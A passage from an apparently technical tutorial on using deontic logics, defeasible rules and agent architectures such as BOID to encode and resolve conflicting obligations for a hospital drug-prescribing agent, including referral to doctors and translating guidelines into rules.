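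The usual interpretation of O assigns each situation a set of ideal worlds, in which everything goes as the norms require. `Oa` is true if a holds in all of these worlds, and `Pa` is true if a holds in at least one. In the hospital's ideal worlds, treatment starts by 14:00 and nobody releases an unconfirmed dose. The actual world need not be ideal, so `Oa` doesn't imply a, and a program can represent a violated duty.

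### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a set of four harmless-looking sentences that this logic cannot handle. The following version supposes that somebody on the ward overlooks the allergy entry:

1. Nobody may give this patient penicillin.
2. If nobody gives it, the ward must leave the observation bed free.
3. If somebody gives it, the ward must observe the patient in that bed.
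4. Somebody has given it.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has violated the first. The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With p for "the patient has received penicillin" and b for "the patient is in the observation bed", the most literal translation is:

```
1   O¬p
2   O(¬p → ¬b)
3   p → Ob
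4   p
```

A contradiction follows in three steps:

```
5   O¬b       from 1 and 2, by axiom K
6   Ob        from 3 and 4
7   ¬O¬b      from 6, by axiom D and the definition of P
```

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could derive a duty to give a second dose. Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but the agent could still derive that duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that in any system of this type, a single pair of conflicting duties such as `Ob` and `O¬b` makes everything obligatory.

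The developer could instead translate sentences 2 and 3 differently. There are four combinations:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem | Duty about the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `O(¬p → ¬b)` | `p → Ob` | Contradiction | Both, and everything else |
| `¬p → O¬b` | `p → Ob` | 2 follows from 4 | Observe the patient |
| `O(¬p → ¬b)` | `O(p → b)` | 3 follows from 1 | Leave the bed free |
| `¬p → O¬b` | `O(p → b)` | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 | None |

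The last three are consistent but redundant. In this logic, an if-then formula with a false condition is true whatever comes after the arrow. Once somebody has given penicillin, `¬p → O¬b` is true, but so is `¬p → Ob`. If an investigator asks what the ward should have done with the bed had nobody given penicillin, they can therefore get any answer. Similarly, p is false in every ideal world, so the ban alone implies `O(p → b)`, and it also implies that anyone who has received penicillin must leave the bed.

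The third combination is the most dangerous. It passes a consistency check, yet the only duty it contains about the bed is to leave it free, even though the patient may be having an allergic reaction.

The second combination gives the right duty, but it also implies `O(¬p ∧ b)`, a duty to ensure that the patient has had no penicillin and is under observation for it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. It arises because O ranges only over worlds in which nobody made the mistake, which excludes the worlds containing the best response to it.

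Rules about how to do a forbidden thing cause a related problem, known as the gentle murderer. Suppose penicillin is forbidden, but a rule requires anybody who gives it anyway to do so under supervision. Giving penicillin under supervision implies giving it, so rule RM turns the duty to supervise into a duty to give penicillin. Separating earlier duties from later ones doesn't help, as McNamara and Prakken point out for the original puzzle, because both duties concern the same moment. One remedy they discuss is to put only the manner of the act inside the obligation operator. The developer would write "if somebody gives penicillin, a doctor must be present", which implies no duty to give penicillin.

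### Obligations with a condition inside

Logicians have also put the condition inside the operator. `O(b/p)` means that b is obligatory given p. In an interpretation due to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, the logic ranks possible worlds from best to worst, and `O(b/p)` is true if b holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. For the hospital, a suitable ranking is:

```
best     no penicillin, bed free
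         no penicillin, patient in the bed
         penicillin, patient in the bed
worst    penicillin, bed free
```

In the best world overall, there is no penicillin and the bed is free. Among the worlds with penicillin, the better one has the patient in the bed. So all three rules are true together, and none is redundant.

However, this interpretation doesn't let the agent derive a plain `Ob` from `O(b/p)` and p. The surrounding program has to put the known facts into the condition and check what is obligatory given them. It should include every relevant fact, because an extra one can change the answer. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that it contains poison. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) notes that the framework was an early landmark because it covers both contrary-to-duty rules and rules with exceptions. The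 paper adds a calculus in which a program can search for proofs and counterexamples and show which assumptions led to a duty.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguished between ideal and actual obligations. In the hospital case, the ward ideally ought to leave the bed free but actually ought to observe the patient. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Carmo and Jones leave it unclear which kind should guide action. A developer can resolve this by having the agent act on actual obligations and use ideal ones only to report what went wrong.

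### Defeasible deontic logic

Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues developed defeasible deontic logic, which *A deontic argumentation framework* describes as perhaps the most developed of the deontic formalisms with practical applications. It does without ideal worlds and derives duties from defeasible rules. In a simplified notation, these are:

```
a ⇒O c         if a holds, c is obligatory, unless a stronger reason speaks against it
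a ⇒O c ⊗ d     if a holds, c is obligatory; failing that, d is obligatory
a ~>O c        if a holds, this blocks a duty to do the opposite of c
r1 > r2        rule r1 outranks rule r2
```

The sign ⊗ creates a chain, in which each duty makes up for the failure of the one before. A rule with `~>` is a defeater. It can prevent a conclusion but cannot establish one. The hospital's rules become:

```
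r1:   allergy_on_record  ⇒O  ¬penicillin ⊗ observed
r2:   ¬penicillin        ⇒O  ¬observed
```

The facts are `allergy_on_record` and `penicillin`. The interpreter proves the duty to observe the patient as follows:

1. The condition of r1 is a fact, so r1 applies.
2. The chain in r1 begins with `¬penicillin`. No rule supports the opposite duty, so `¬penicillin` is obligatory.
3. `penicillin` is a fact, so somebody has violated this duty. The interpreter moves on to the next item in the chain, `observed`.
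4. Rule r2 could support the opposite, `¬observed`, but its condition is false. It does not apply.
5. Nothing else speaks against `observed`, so it is obligatory.

The agent ends up with two duties, one violated and one still to perform. The conflicting duty to leave the bed free never arises, because r2 depends on what has happened, not on what should have happened.

A bed manager who wants to plan ahead might use the duty itself, `O¬penicillin`, as the condition of r2. That condition remains true after the mistake, so r1 and r2 support opposite duties. Without a ranking, the interpreter derives neither, and the patient has no bed. Adding `r1 > r2` restores the duty to observe. A reviewer should look for such ties, because they produce no error message.

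The list of duties still contains both "no penicillin" and "observe", and a person may read them as one combined duty, a problem called the pragmatic oddity. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo wrote a paper on this problem for the 2021 conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues.

### Exceptions and damage control

A negative allergy test should lift the ban. In defeasible deontic logic this takes one more line:

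```
r3:   negative_test  ~>O  penicillin
```

If the test is negative, the defeater r3 blocks the duty to withhold penicillin without creating a duty to give it. This requires no ranking, because r1 can establish the duty to withhold only if it outranks r3. To give the record priority over the test, the hospital would add `r1 > r3`.

The defeater r3 also means that a patient who receives penicillin after a negative test need not be observed. A chain moves on to its next duty only after somebody has violated the previous one, and with r3 there is no duty to violate. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, defend the same result for an example about holiday cottages. A cottage must have no fence, and if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea, however, may have fences, and in their view these can be any colour. The hospital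 may well decide differently, since allergy tests can be wrong. It would then add a separate rule that if the record shows an allergy, the patient must be observed after any penicillin, whatever the test found.

A contrary-to-duty rule applies when an obligation is violated but does not permit the violation, although it is easy to mistake for an exception that does. If somebody summarised r1 as "penicillin is allowed if the patient is in the observation bed", an agent with that rule could give penicillin to an allergic patient whenever the bed was free. Hatschka and colleagues remark that, in their example, a white fence is better than a fence of another colour but is still undesirable.

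Exceptions can also replace one duty with its opposite. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whom you ought not to kill unless he is attacking a child, in which case you ought to kill him. A defeater would only remove the ban, so the developer would need a full rule ranked above the ban.

### Input/output logic

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, separates norms from statements of fact. A norm is a pair of a condition and a duty, and it is neither true nor false. van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, similarly describes norms as conditional statements from which one infers obligations. The facts go in, the norms whose conditions they satisfy produce duties, and the duties come out:

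```
norms     (always, ¬p)    (¬p, ¬b)    (p, b)
input     p
output    ¬p, b
```

The norm `(¬p, ¬b)` produces nothing because ¬p is only an output, and this version of the logic doesn't use outputs as inputs. Other versions do, so that duties can build on one another. Here that would put both p and ¬p into the input, and the output would contain everything.

Constrained input/output logic prevents this by keeping only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with a given constraint. To find out what to do after a mistake, the developer uses the facts as the constraint. Any set that contains the ban produces ¬p, which contradicts p, so the logic discards the ban and keeps the other two norms, whose output is b. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses a comparable condition. It marks each formula as a fact or an obligation, and for contrary-to-duty rules it requires the obligations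 to be consistent with the facts.

The constrained output lists what the agent can still do but no longer includes the ban. A developer who also wants to report violations therefore has to run the unconstrained version and compare its output with the facts.

### Violations as costs

In answer set programming, a developer describes a problem with rules, and a program called a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. A weak constraint, written `:~`, makes a set more expensive instead of eliminating it. The developer gives each weak constraint a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the cost at the highest level first. Hatschka and colleagues use this to encode norms. Their method, applied to the hospital, gives:

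```
:~ -F(penicillin), not negative_test.    [1:3]
:~ Do(penicillin), -O(observe).          [1:2]
:~ -Do(penicillin), -F(observe).         [1:2]
```

The brackets contain the weight and then the level. The first line adds a penalty of 1 at level 3 if penicillin is not forbidden and there is no negative test. The second adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 if somebody gives penicillin and observation is not obligatory. The third is the rule about leaving the bed free.

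These lines are added to a common core that Hatschka and colleagues use for every set of norms. In the core, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, and the agent does everything obligatory and nothing forbidden. Each obligation or prohibition also adds a penalty of 1 at level 1, which helps keep the solver from adding unnecessary ones.

Once somebody has given penicillin, the solver has three options:

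| Status of observation | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither obligatory nor forbidden | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three cost the same at level 3, so level 2 decides, and observation is obligatory.

The cost of 1 at level 3 is the only trace of the original mistake. The core doesn't allow anything to be both forbidden and done, so the winning set contains `-F(penicillin)`, which literally means penicillin is not forbidden. An auditor who saw only this set would conclude that nobody had broken a rule. The agent should therefore also log which weak constraints added to the cost.

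Exceptions work differently here than in the chain. After a negative test, the second line still requires observation unless the developer also adds `not negative_test` to it.

### Choosing between the three

All three notations give the right duty about the bed, so the choice depends mainly on what they do with the broken ban and how much they cost to run:

| Notation | The broken ban | Worst-case computing time |
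|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Stays in force, counted as violated | Proportional to the size of the rule set |
| Constrained input/output logic | Drops out of the output | Exponential with known methods |
| Answer sets with weak constraints | Appears only as a cost | Exponential with known methods |

The first running time applies to rules without variables. A rule about every patient and every drug has to be expanded into one rule for each patient-drug pair, so with 500 patients and 1,000 drugs it becomes 500,000 rules. Checking whether a set of formulas in standard deontic logic is consistent also takes exponential time in the worst case with known methods.

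Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to running times on small rule sets. Hatschka and colleagues used their encoding in a program that checks a Pac-Man player's moves against rules that forbid eating certain ghosts. With a ban on eating any ghost, the running time averaged 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for an earlier version based on SPINdle, a prover for defeasible deontic logic. They took the 10.1-second figure from the earlier publication, so different hardware may explain part of the difference. Either time would be fast enough for the prescribing agent.

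For the prescribing agent, defeasible deontic logic is the better choice, mainly because it still represents a duty after it has been violated. Answer sets are more attractive if the hospital wants to weigh many small violations against a large one. Hatschka and colleagues do this by giving different weights to norms at the same level.

### Deadlines and duties that last

In all the versions above, `penicillin` means that the patient has received penicillin at some time. After the first dose, `penicillin` stays true, so a second dose doesn't change its value. In defeasible deontic logic, the agent would register no new violation. In the other two, the ban has already disappeared from the result, so nothing forbids the second dose. The simplest fix is to write a separate ban for each dose or each moment, so that breaking one leaves the others in force.

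Obligations relate to time in two main ways. An obligation to achieve something requires it to be true at least once within a period, and an obligation to maintain something requires it to be true throughout.

| Duty | Kind | When the agent can detect a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Start treatment by 14:00 | Achieve | Only when 14:00 passes without treatment |
| Give no penicillin while the ban applies | Maintain | At the first dose |
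| Observe the patient after penicillin | Maintain | As soon as the patient leaves the bed |

For each deadline, the hospital has to decide whether the duty continues after it passes. A hotel's duty to hold a room until 18:00 ends at 18:00, but a patient due treatment by 14:00 still needs it afterwards. A chain can express the continuing duty as "start treatment by 14:00; otherwise, start it at once and call a doctor". As with promises, a clock event has to signal that the deadline has passed. The hospital also has to decide whether early action fulfils the duty, for instance if an ambulance crew gave the patient a suitable antibiotic before the diagnosis at 10:00.

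Duties to maintain a state are harder to encode, because other people's actions or outside events can violate them. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of keeping a child dry, which may require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming as well as not pouring water on the child. Similarly, the prescribing agent can easily refrain from releasing penicillin itself, but to keep the patient free of the drug it also has to watch what other wards order. Hatschka and colleagues concede that their encoding is cumbersome for such duties and suggest that extensions with temporal logic may work better.

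Engineers often write requirements for autonomous systems in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) argues that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about such systems' obligations, and proposes a deontic logic of agency for rules such as traffic laws. One reason is that a temporal formula can classify a run as a failure because treatment starts at 14:30, after the deadline, without specifying what the agent is still obliged to do for the patient at 14:01.

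Rules also have their own dates. *Interactions between Normative Systems and Software Cognitive Agents* (Riveret, 2008) distinguishes the time when a legal provision is in force from the time when it has effect. If the hospital adopts a rule on Monday that applies to admissions from Thursday, the program needs both dates. Otherwise an auditor may judge Tuesday's decisions by a rule that did not yet apply to them.

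### Two kinds of permission

Standard deontic logic treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, which is called weak permission. A strong permission comes from a norm that explicitly allows something. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) use an input/output logic in which some norms produce obligations and others produce strong permissions.

Weak and explicit permissions behave differently when the rules change. Suppose the hospital bans a drug the agent was free to give. If the drug was only weakly permitted, the permission disappears. If an older rule explicitly allowed it, the two rules conflict, and somebody has to decide which one prevails. Explicit permission therefore creates more work, but it exposes the disagreement.

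Weak permission is also unreliable when the list of prohibitions is incomplete. A drug that nobody thought to mention is weakly permitted, even if it is lethal. Conflicts make this worse because they can remove a prohibition that is on the list. If the 14:00 deadline conflicts with the ban on unconfirmed doses and neither outranks the other, a cautious interpreter derives neither duty. Releasing the dose is then not forbidden, so it is weakly permitted, and an agent that checks only for prohibitions will release an unconfirmed dose.

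An agent that can injure people should therefore need a strong permission for each dangerous action and treat everything else as forbidden. For the prescribing agent, a confirmed dose must trigger a norm that explicitly allows its release. The defeater r3 doesn't provide such a norm, so if the hospital wants the agent to give amoxicillin after a negative test, the hospital must write that permission separately.

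### General safety rules

All the rules so far concern one drug and one allergy. John Fox and Subrata Das discussed using deontic operators in safety rules in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). A decade earlier, Fox's *Safe expert systems* (1990) described growing worry about decision support in medicine and industrial process control, where action may be urgent and information incomplete.

A general rule refers to hazards instead of particular drugs. An invented example for the hospital is:

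```
hazard(Action, Harm), done(Action), detects(Check, Harm)  ⇒O  Check
```

If somebody has done something that may cause harm, and a check would detect the harm, the check is obligatory. Given that penicillin may cause a reaction in this patient and that observation detects reactions, the agent can derive the duty to observe without r1. The same rule would cover every other drug in the database.

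The rule is too broad to apply literally. Almost any drug can cause a reaction in somebody, so the observation beds would fill within a day. The developer would have to add a threshold for how likely and how severe the harm must be, and a clinician would have to set it. General rules give people fewer rules to review, but they make the definition of "hazard" much more important.

### Can the experts approve the rules?

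Pharmacists and doctors must approve the rules, and few of them can read a formula such as `O(¬p → ¬b)`. The objection that these logics are too intricate for them is serious. The four translations of Chisholm's sentences look almost alike, and one of them would deny an observation bed to a patient in danger. Even specialists make mistakes. In 2017, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen published a paper on a conflict between some of the conditions in Carmo and Jones's logic, and Carmo and Jones published a revised version in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists both publications and a repository for Lean 4, a system that checks proofs by computer.

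Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, holds that theoretical complexity should not stand in the way of users who may be experts in another field, and recommends examples, case studies and documentation. For safety rules, examples are probably the most useful of these. Clinicians don't need to approve the logic. They need to approve what follows from it, and a program can work that out for each combination of facts. Rules r1 to r3 yield:

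| Penicillin given | Negative test | Ban on penicillin | Observation bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | In force | Leave free |
| Yes | No | In force and violated | Observe the patient |
| No | Yes | Lifted | Leave free |
| Yes | Yes | Lifted | No duty |

A doctor can check this table in a minute and may well object to the last row. If so, the logician has to change the rules until the table is right.

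With ten yes-or-no conditions, the table would have 1,024 rows, too many for anyone to read carefully. The developer can show the clinicians only the rows where somebody has violated a duty, an exception applies or the rules yield no duty, since mistakes are most likely there.

Clinicians can also help earlier. The method of Hatschka and colleagues begins by sorting each norm into one of six kinds, including duties with exceptions and duties that arise from a violation. A pharmacist can do this without knowing formal logic by answering a question such as "If the patient is under observation, is it all right to give penicillin, or is it still wrong?" The developer writes an exception if the pharmacist says it is all right, or a chain if it is still wrong.

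## Deciding when goals, commitments and obligations conflict

Suppose the pharmacy agent has not answered by 13:50, three hours after its confirmation of the doxycycline dose was due. The hospital requires treatment to start by 14:00 and forbids the release of any unconfirmed dose. Unless the confirmation arrives in time, the prescribing agent will violate one of these norms.

A deontic logic can represent two conflicting norms, but it doesn't determine which one should take priority. To decide, the agent needs a ranking of the norms, a method for working one out, or a person to ask.

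### BOID

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives an agent separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (BOID), each a set of defeasible rules. The agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override. It then repeatedly applies the highest-ranking applicable rule and adds the conclusion to a set called an extension. A rule isn't applicable if the extension already contains the opposite of its conclusion, so when two rules conflict, the one applied first prevails. After each step, the agent returns to its belief rules to work out what follows from the new conclusion.

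At first, let the timely start of treatment be merely the agent's own goal, which in BOID is a desire:

```
belief       started      →  released
belief       ¬released    →  ¬started
desire       pneumonia    →  started
obligation   unconfirmed  →  ¬released
```

Here `started` means that treatment starts by 14:00, and `released` that the agent releases the dose in time for that. The order of the components determines the result:

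| Order | Conclusions added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations before desires | `¬released`, then `¬started` | The agent holds the dose, and treatment is late |
| Desires before obligations | `started`, then `released` | The agent releases an unconfirmed dose |

Broersen and colleagues call an agent "social" if its obligations override its desires, and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. The label "selfish" is a little unfair here, since the agent wants to treat a patient. Dastani and van der Torre (2002) give a better example in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*. An agent going to a conference in Washington is obliged to take a cheap room and wants to stay near the venue, but there are no cheap rooms there. The social agent takes a cheap room further away, and the selfish one takes an expensive room nearby.

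The four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues recommend the six orders that put beliefs first, because the others lead to wishful thinking. If a prescribing agent put desires before beliefs, its desire to start treatment might lead it to conclude that it had already done so.

A "social" agent may still break rules. The label means only that obligations come before desires, so it also covers agents that rank beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. In such an agent, a plan already adopted to release the dose before 14:00 would override the ban. Broersen and colleagues rank intentions high in these agents to keep them from changing course too easily. A buyer who wants a norm-abiding agent should ask for one in which obligations come directly after beliefs.

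Riveret argues that agents should have some freedom to violate norms, because norms should control autonomous agents from outside without taking away their autonomy. A hospital has little reason to give its prescribing agent that freedom, except when complying with one norm means violating another.

That is the situation at 13:50. The hospital imposed the deadline, so it belongs among the obligations, next to the ban, and the order of the components can't separate the two. The developer can give every single rule its own rank, which settles the matter but requires somebody to have decided it already. Otherwise, the agent constructs an extension for each possibility. With an extra rule that a late start requires a call to a doctor, these are:

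```
{ ¬released, ¬started, call_doctor }
{ started, released }
```

The agent completes both sets before choosing because breaking one duty can create another. In an example Broersen and colleagues take from earlier work, Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and can't do both. If he doesn't do Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him would damage Al's reputation, so Al should compare whole outcomes, not just the two tasks.

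Broersen and colleagues list six ways of selecting an extension, including picking one at random and picking the one that overlaps most with the others, but admit that these "all have their drawbacks". None of the six is based on how much harm each outcome would do, a question they leave to later research. One of their prototypes resolves conflicts within a component by applying the rules from top to bottom, as Prolog does. In a prescribing agent built that way, the order of two rules could determine whether the patient gets an unconfirmed dose.

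### BIO and normative KGP agents

Governatori and Rotolo (2007), in *BIO Logical Agents*, rebuild BOID's agent types in defeasible logic, using beliefs, intentions and obligations. With `⇒I` for a rule that produces an intention, the agent's plan and the ban become:

```
pneumonia    ⇒I  released
unconfirmed  ⇒O  ¬released
```

Governatori and Rotolo call an agent social if its obligations prevail over its intentions. This is stricter than BOID's definition, so two suppliers could both call their agents social even if the agents behave differently at 13:50. Governatori and Rotolo show that an agent that meets their stricter definition either needs more complex computation or has some philosophical drawbacks. Rotolo takes a related approach in *Norm Compliance of Rule-Based Cognitive Agents*, where an agent reconsiders its intentions in order to comply with norms. Under this approach, the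 prescribing agent would drop its plan to release the dose once it found that the ban still applied.

If nobody has ranked the deadline and the ban, they cancel each other out, and an agent that needs explicit permission to release a drug will hold the dose. Because the duty to meet the deadline has disappeared, the agent will not count the deadline as violated, and a rule that calls a doctor after a missed deadline will never apply. The developer should make the agent raise an alarm whenever two duties cancel each other out.

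Normative KGP agents derive their obligations and prohibitions from the roles they play, and these can change while the agent runs. In the underlying KGP model, specified by Kakas and colleagues, an agent chooses its goals using logic programming with priorities, in which one rule can outrank another under stated conditions. The hospital could use this to rank the ban above the deadline when a doctor is on the ward, and the deadline above the ban when a doctor has recorded that the patient is getting worse. If both conditions hold at 13:50, the agent has two conflicting preferences and needs a way to decide between them.

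### Arguing which norm prevails

Preferences can themselves be the conclusions of arguments, which other arguments can attack. At 13:50 the agent might have these:

| Name | Argument |
|---|---|
| R | Release the dose, because treatment must start by 14:00 |
| H | Hold the dose, because nobody has confirmed it |
| P | H outranks R, because a wrong dose would do more harm than a short delay |
| Q | The delay may not be short, because the pharmacy is already three hours late |

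R and H attack each other. With only these two arguments, the grounded extension is empty and the agent has no recommendation. P cancels R's attack on H, so the agent holds the dose. Q then attacks P, and the agent is undecided again. This time it can show that it lacks an estimate of how long the confirmation will take, which a nurse might be able to supply with a phone call.

In a hospital, the arguments for holding and for releasing may come from different departments. The Jiminy architecture addresses such cases. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, it takes the arguments and preferences of several stakeholders, such as a system's user, its manufacturer and law enforcement, and works out which actions the agent may perform, even if none complies with every norm. The pharmacy could then maintain the argument for holding and the infection specialists the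 argument for releasing, without either having to approve the other's rules. They would still have to agree on whose preferences count when the arguments tie. The thesis also warns that methods based on explicit norms often struggle where the consequences of an action are unclear and the agent can't avoid breaking a rule, both of which are true at 13:50.

### The value-driven agent

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, present a design that learns its priorities from the judgements of ethicists. Their example is a robot that helps to care for an elderly person. It chooses an action in three steps:

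1. The robot reduces what it perceives to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication.
2. A decision tree scores each of six actions on seven duties. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score that it violates it.
3. A "principle" compares the actions in pairs and sorts them. The robot performs the one at the top.

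The principle has ten clauses. Each sets a minimum for the difference between two actions' scores on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. A program derives the clauses by generalising from pairs of actions where ethicists agreed on which was better.

In the worked example, the robot has reminded the patient to take a medicine, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Four actions satisfy at least one duty. Their scores differ on four of the seven duties:

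| Action | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to waiting position | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning the patient scores 2 points higher than charging on avoiding harm, and 1 point lower on both readiness and autonomy. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher on avoiding harm, even if it scores much lower on readiness and autonomy, so warning is preferable to charging. Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, where warning scores higher. The robot therefore warns the patient that it will notify an overseer if the refusal continues.

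To justify this, Liao and colleagues translate the scores and clauses into arguments. Each of the four actions has an argument based on the assumption that the action's consequences are acceptable. The clause about harm and the scores for warning together produce an argument that the consequences of charging are unacceptable. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it is accepted.

If a carer asks why the robot didn't charge its battery, it can reply that avoiding harm to the patient mattered more than being ready, even with some loss of the patient's autonomy. It can also explain that doing good didn't affect the choice because both actions scored the same on it. Liao and colleagues prove that this reconstruction always accepts exactly the actions that the principle can rank first, so the justification matches the decision. They don't test whether carers find the justification convincing,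 and it can't yet include the ethicists' cases behind a clause.

For the conflict at 13:50, the hospital would need its own scores and cases. The scores here are invented:

| Action | Start on time | Avoid a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Release the dose | 2 | −2 |
| Hold it and tell nobody | −2 | 2 |
| Hold it and call a doctor | −1 | 2 |

Suppose clinicians have judged only one pair of actions, and decided that holding the dose without telling anyone is better than releasing it. The least restrictive clause that fits this judgement accepts any action that is less than 4 points worse at avoiding a wrong dose. It rules out releasing the dose, but it doesn't rank holding the dose and telling nobody against holding it and calling a doctor. Because the clinicians haven't compared these two options, the agent might leave the patient untreated without telling anyone. If they also judge that calling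 a doctor is better than telling nobody, every principle that fits both judgements puts calling a doctor first.

Liao and colleagues also let the agent argue about the facts before it ranks any actions. In their example, the robot perceives its battery as both low and fully charged, and must decide which to believe. The prescribing agent should likewise first check whether a confirmation went to the wrong system, because if one did, there is no conflict to settle.

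### Fixed orders or argued priorities

The methods differ in what they recommend at 13:50 and in what people have to supply beforehand:

| Method | Recommendation at 13:50 | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|---|
| BOID, deadline as a desire | Hold if obligations come first, release if desires do | An order of the components |
| BOID, deadline as an obligation | Two outcomes to choose from | A rank for each norm, or a way of choosing |
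| Defeasible logic, as in BIO agents | Neither duty, so hold without an alarm | A ranking of the two norms |
| Normative KGP | Depends on the conditions at the time | Preferences with conditions |
| Arguments R, H, P and Q | Undecided until somebody estimates the delay | Arguments about the preferences |
| Value-driven agent | Hold and call a doctor | Scores and at least two judged cases |

A fixed order lets people know in advance what the agent will do. Dastani and van der Torre argue that broad agent types are most useful where developers can't specify the agent's behaviour for every situation. But an order of components gives the ban on unconfirmed doses the same rank as a duty to fill in a form. It may also give a promise the same rank as a hospital rule, since BOID's obligations include social commitments. Dastani and van der Torre accept that many applications will have to rank some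 obligations above certain desires and others below them, and they suggest dividing the components further. Each division makes the order fit the application better but gives reviewers more to check.

Liao and colleagues reject fixed hierarchies of duties because which duty matters most depends on the context. They also criticise a method that ranks norms by moral values, saying its designers chose the values arbitrarily and without ethicists. Their own method relies on cases where ethicists agree. But at 13:50 a pharmacist and an infection specialist may well disagree, and the hospital then has to decide whose judgement to use. Once the program has turned the judgements into clauses of seven numbers each, few clinicians could spot a clause they disagree with. In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) want a successor to BOID to make explicit the reasoning by which an agent adopts and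 prioritises its goals. This would make preferences easier to inspect, but it wouldn't settle who is entitled to set them.

How the agent should resolve conflicts depends largely on whether the hospital can list them in advance. Twenty norms form 190 pairs, which a committee could review in a few meetings, especially as most pairs never conflict, but two hundred norms form 19,900 pairs. The prescribing agent has few norms, so a fixed ranking of individual norms suits it better. The committee can argue about preferences at length while it writes the ranking, and the running agent can then argue only about facts. If the agent argued about preferences at 13:50, it could release an unconfirmed dose because of one false premise that nobody had time to check.

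### Handing the decision to a person

The agent can also leave the decision to somebody else. The value-driven robot has an action for this, notifying an overseer, but it ranks that action like any other, and in the example it comes second to a warning. In a safety-critical setting, the language should make referral compulsory in at least two situations:

- Every available action violates a norm, and the hospital has not approved a ranking that covers the norms involved.
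- There is an approved ranking, but it depends on a fact that the agent can't establish, such as how long a delay will last.

A referral rule also has to specify what the agent does while it waits. Broersen and colleagues point out that an agent has to choose something even when its method of choosing is problematic, and waiting is a choice too. Holding the dose is the sensible default, because the agent can still release it later, whereas it can't take back a drug the patient has swallowed. But if no doctor has answered by 14:00, holding the dose means putting the ban above the deadline. The hospital therefore still has to set a preference between the two, although referral limits how long that preference applies.

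At 13:50 it is probably too late to ask a doctor. If doctors can take 40 minutes to respond and the ward needs 10 minutes to give the drug, the agent must refer the case by 13:10. It could refer the case much earlier, because it has known since 10:50 that the pharmacy agent broke its promise. The developer should therefore calculate the latest useful time for a referral and set it as a separate deadline.

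The hospital must also decide what the doctor may do. A doctor with the necessary authority could confirm the dose by checking it, which would end the conflict. The hospital could also let the doctor grant a dispensation, an exemption from an obligation that would otherwise apply, so that the agent may release the dose unconfirmed. The agent must record which happened, because if it records a dispensation as a confirmation, the next nurse will believe that somebody checked the dose.

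Doctors who receive too many referrals may start to approve them without reading them. The hospital should therefore count how often each pair of norms leads to a referral. If the same pair keeps coming up and doctors nearly always decide it the same way, the committee can consider adding that decision to the approved ranking.

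## Translating guidelines and regulations, and checking the result

The hospital rules in the earlier examples were already formal, but real hospitals have guidelines, policies and laws written in ordinary sentences, and somebody has to translate these into rules that a program can apply. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced translator manages only four or five pages a day. At that rate, a 100-page guideline takes one person about a month. Mistakes in translation are also hard to notice later, because a program applies a mistranslated rule just as consistently as a correct one.

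### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the hospital's guideline contains the sentence "Do not give penicillin to allergic patients." The translator first works out what each term means. "Penicillin" means a class of drugs that includes amoxicillin, so the program needs a list of the drugs in that class. "Allergic" could mean that the patient has an allergy, that the record shows one, or that a doctor has confirmed one. "Give" describes what a nurse does, but the prescribing agent releases doses.

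Agreeing on these terms first makes translations much more consistent. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced translators put the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When they worked independently, about half of their terms matched in meaning but only 3 per cent of their rules did. After they agreed on a list of terms, between 26 and 53 per cent of the rules matched. Because translators who share a vocabulary can still differ on about half the rules, a hospital should have two people translate its most dangerous rules separately and then discuss every difference.

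Next, the translator looks for conditions and exceptions. Words such as "unless" and "except" are easy to find, but an exception may also appear in another chapter. "Only" needs particular care. "Release a dose only if the pharmacy has confirmed it" prohibits releasing unconfirmed doses, and a translator who writes just "if the dose is confirmed, release is permitted" omits that prohibition.

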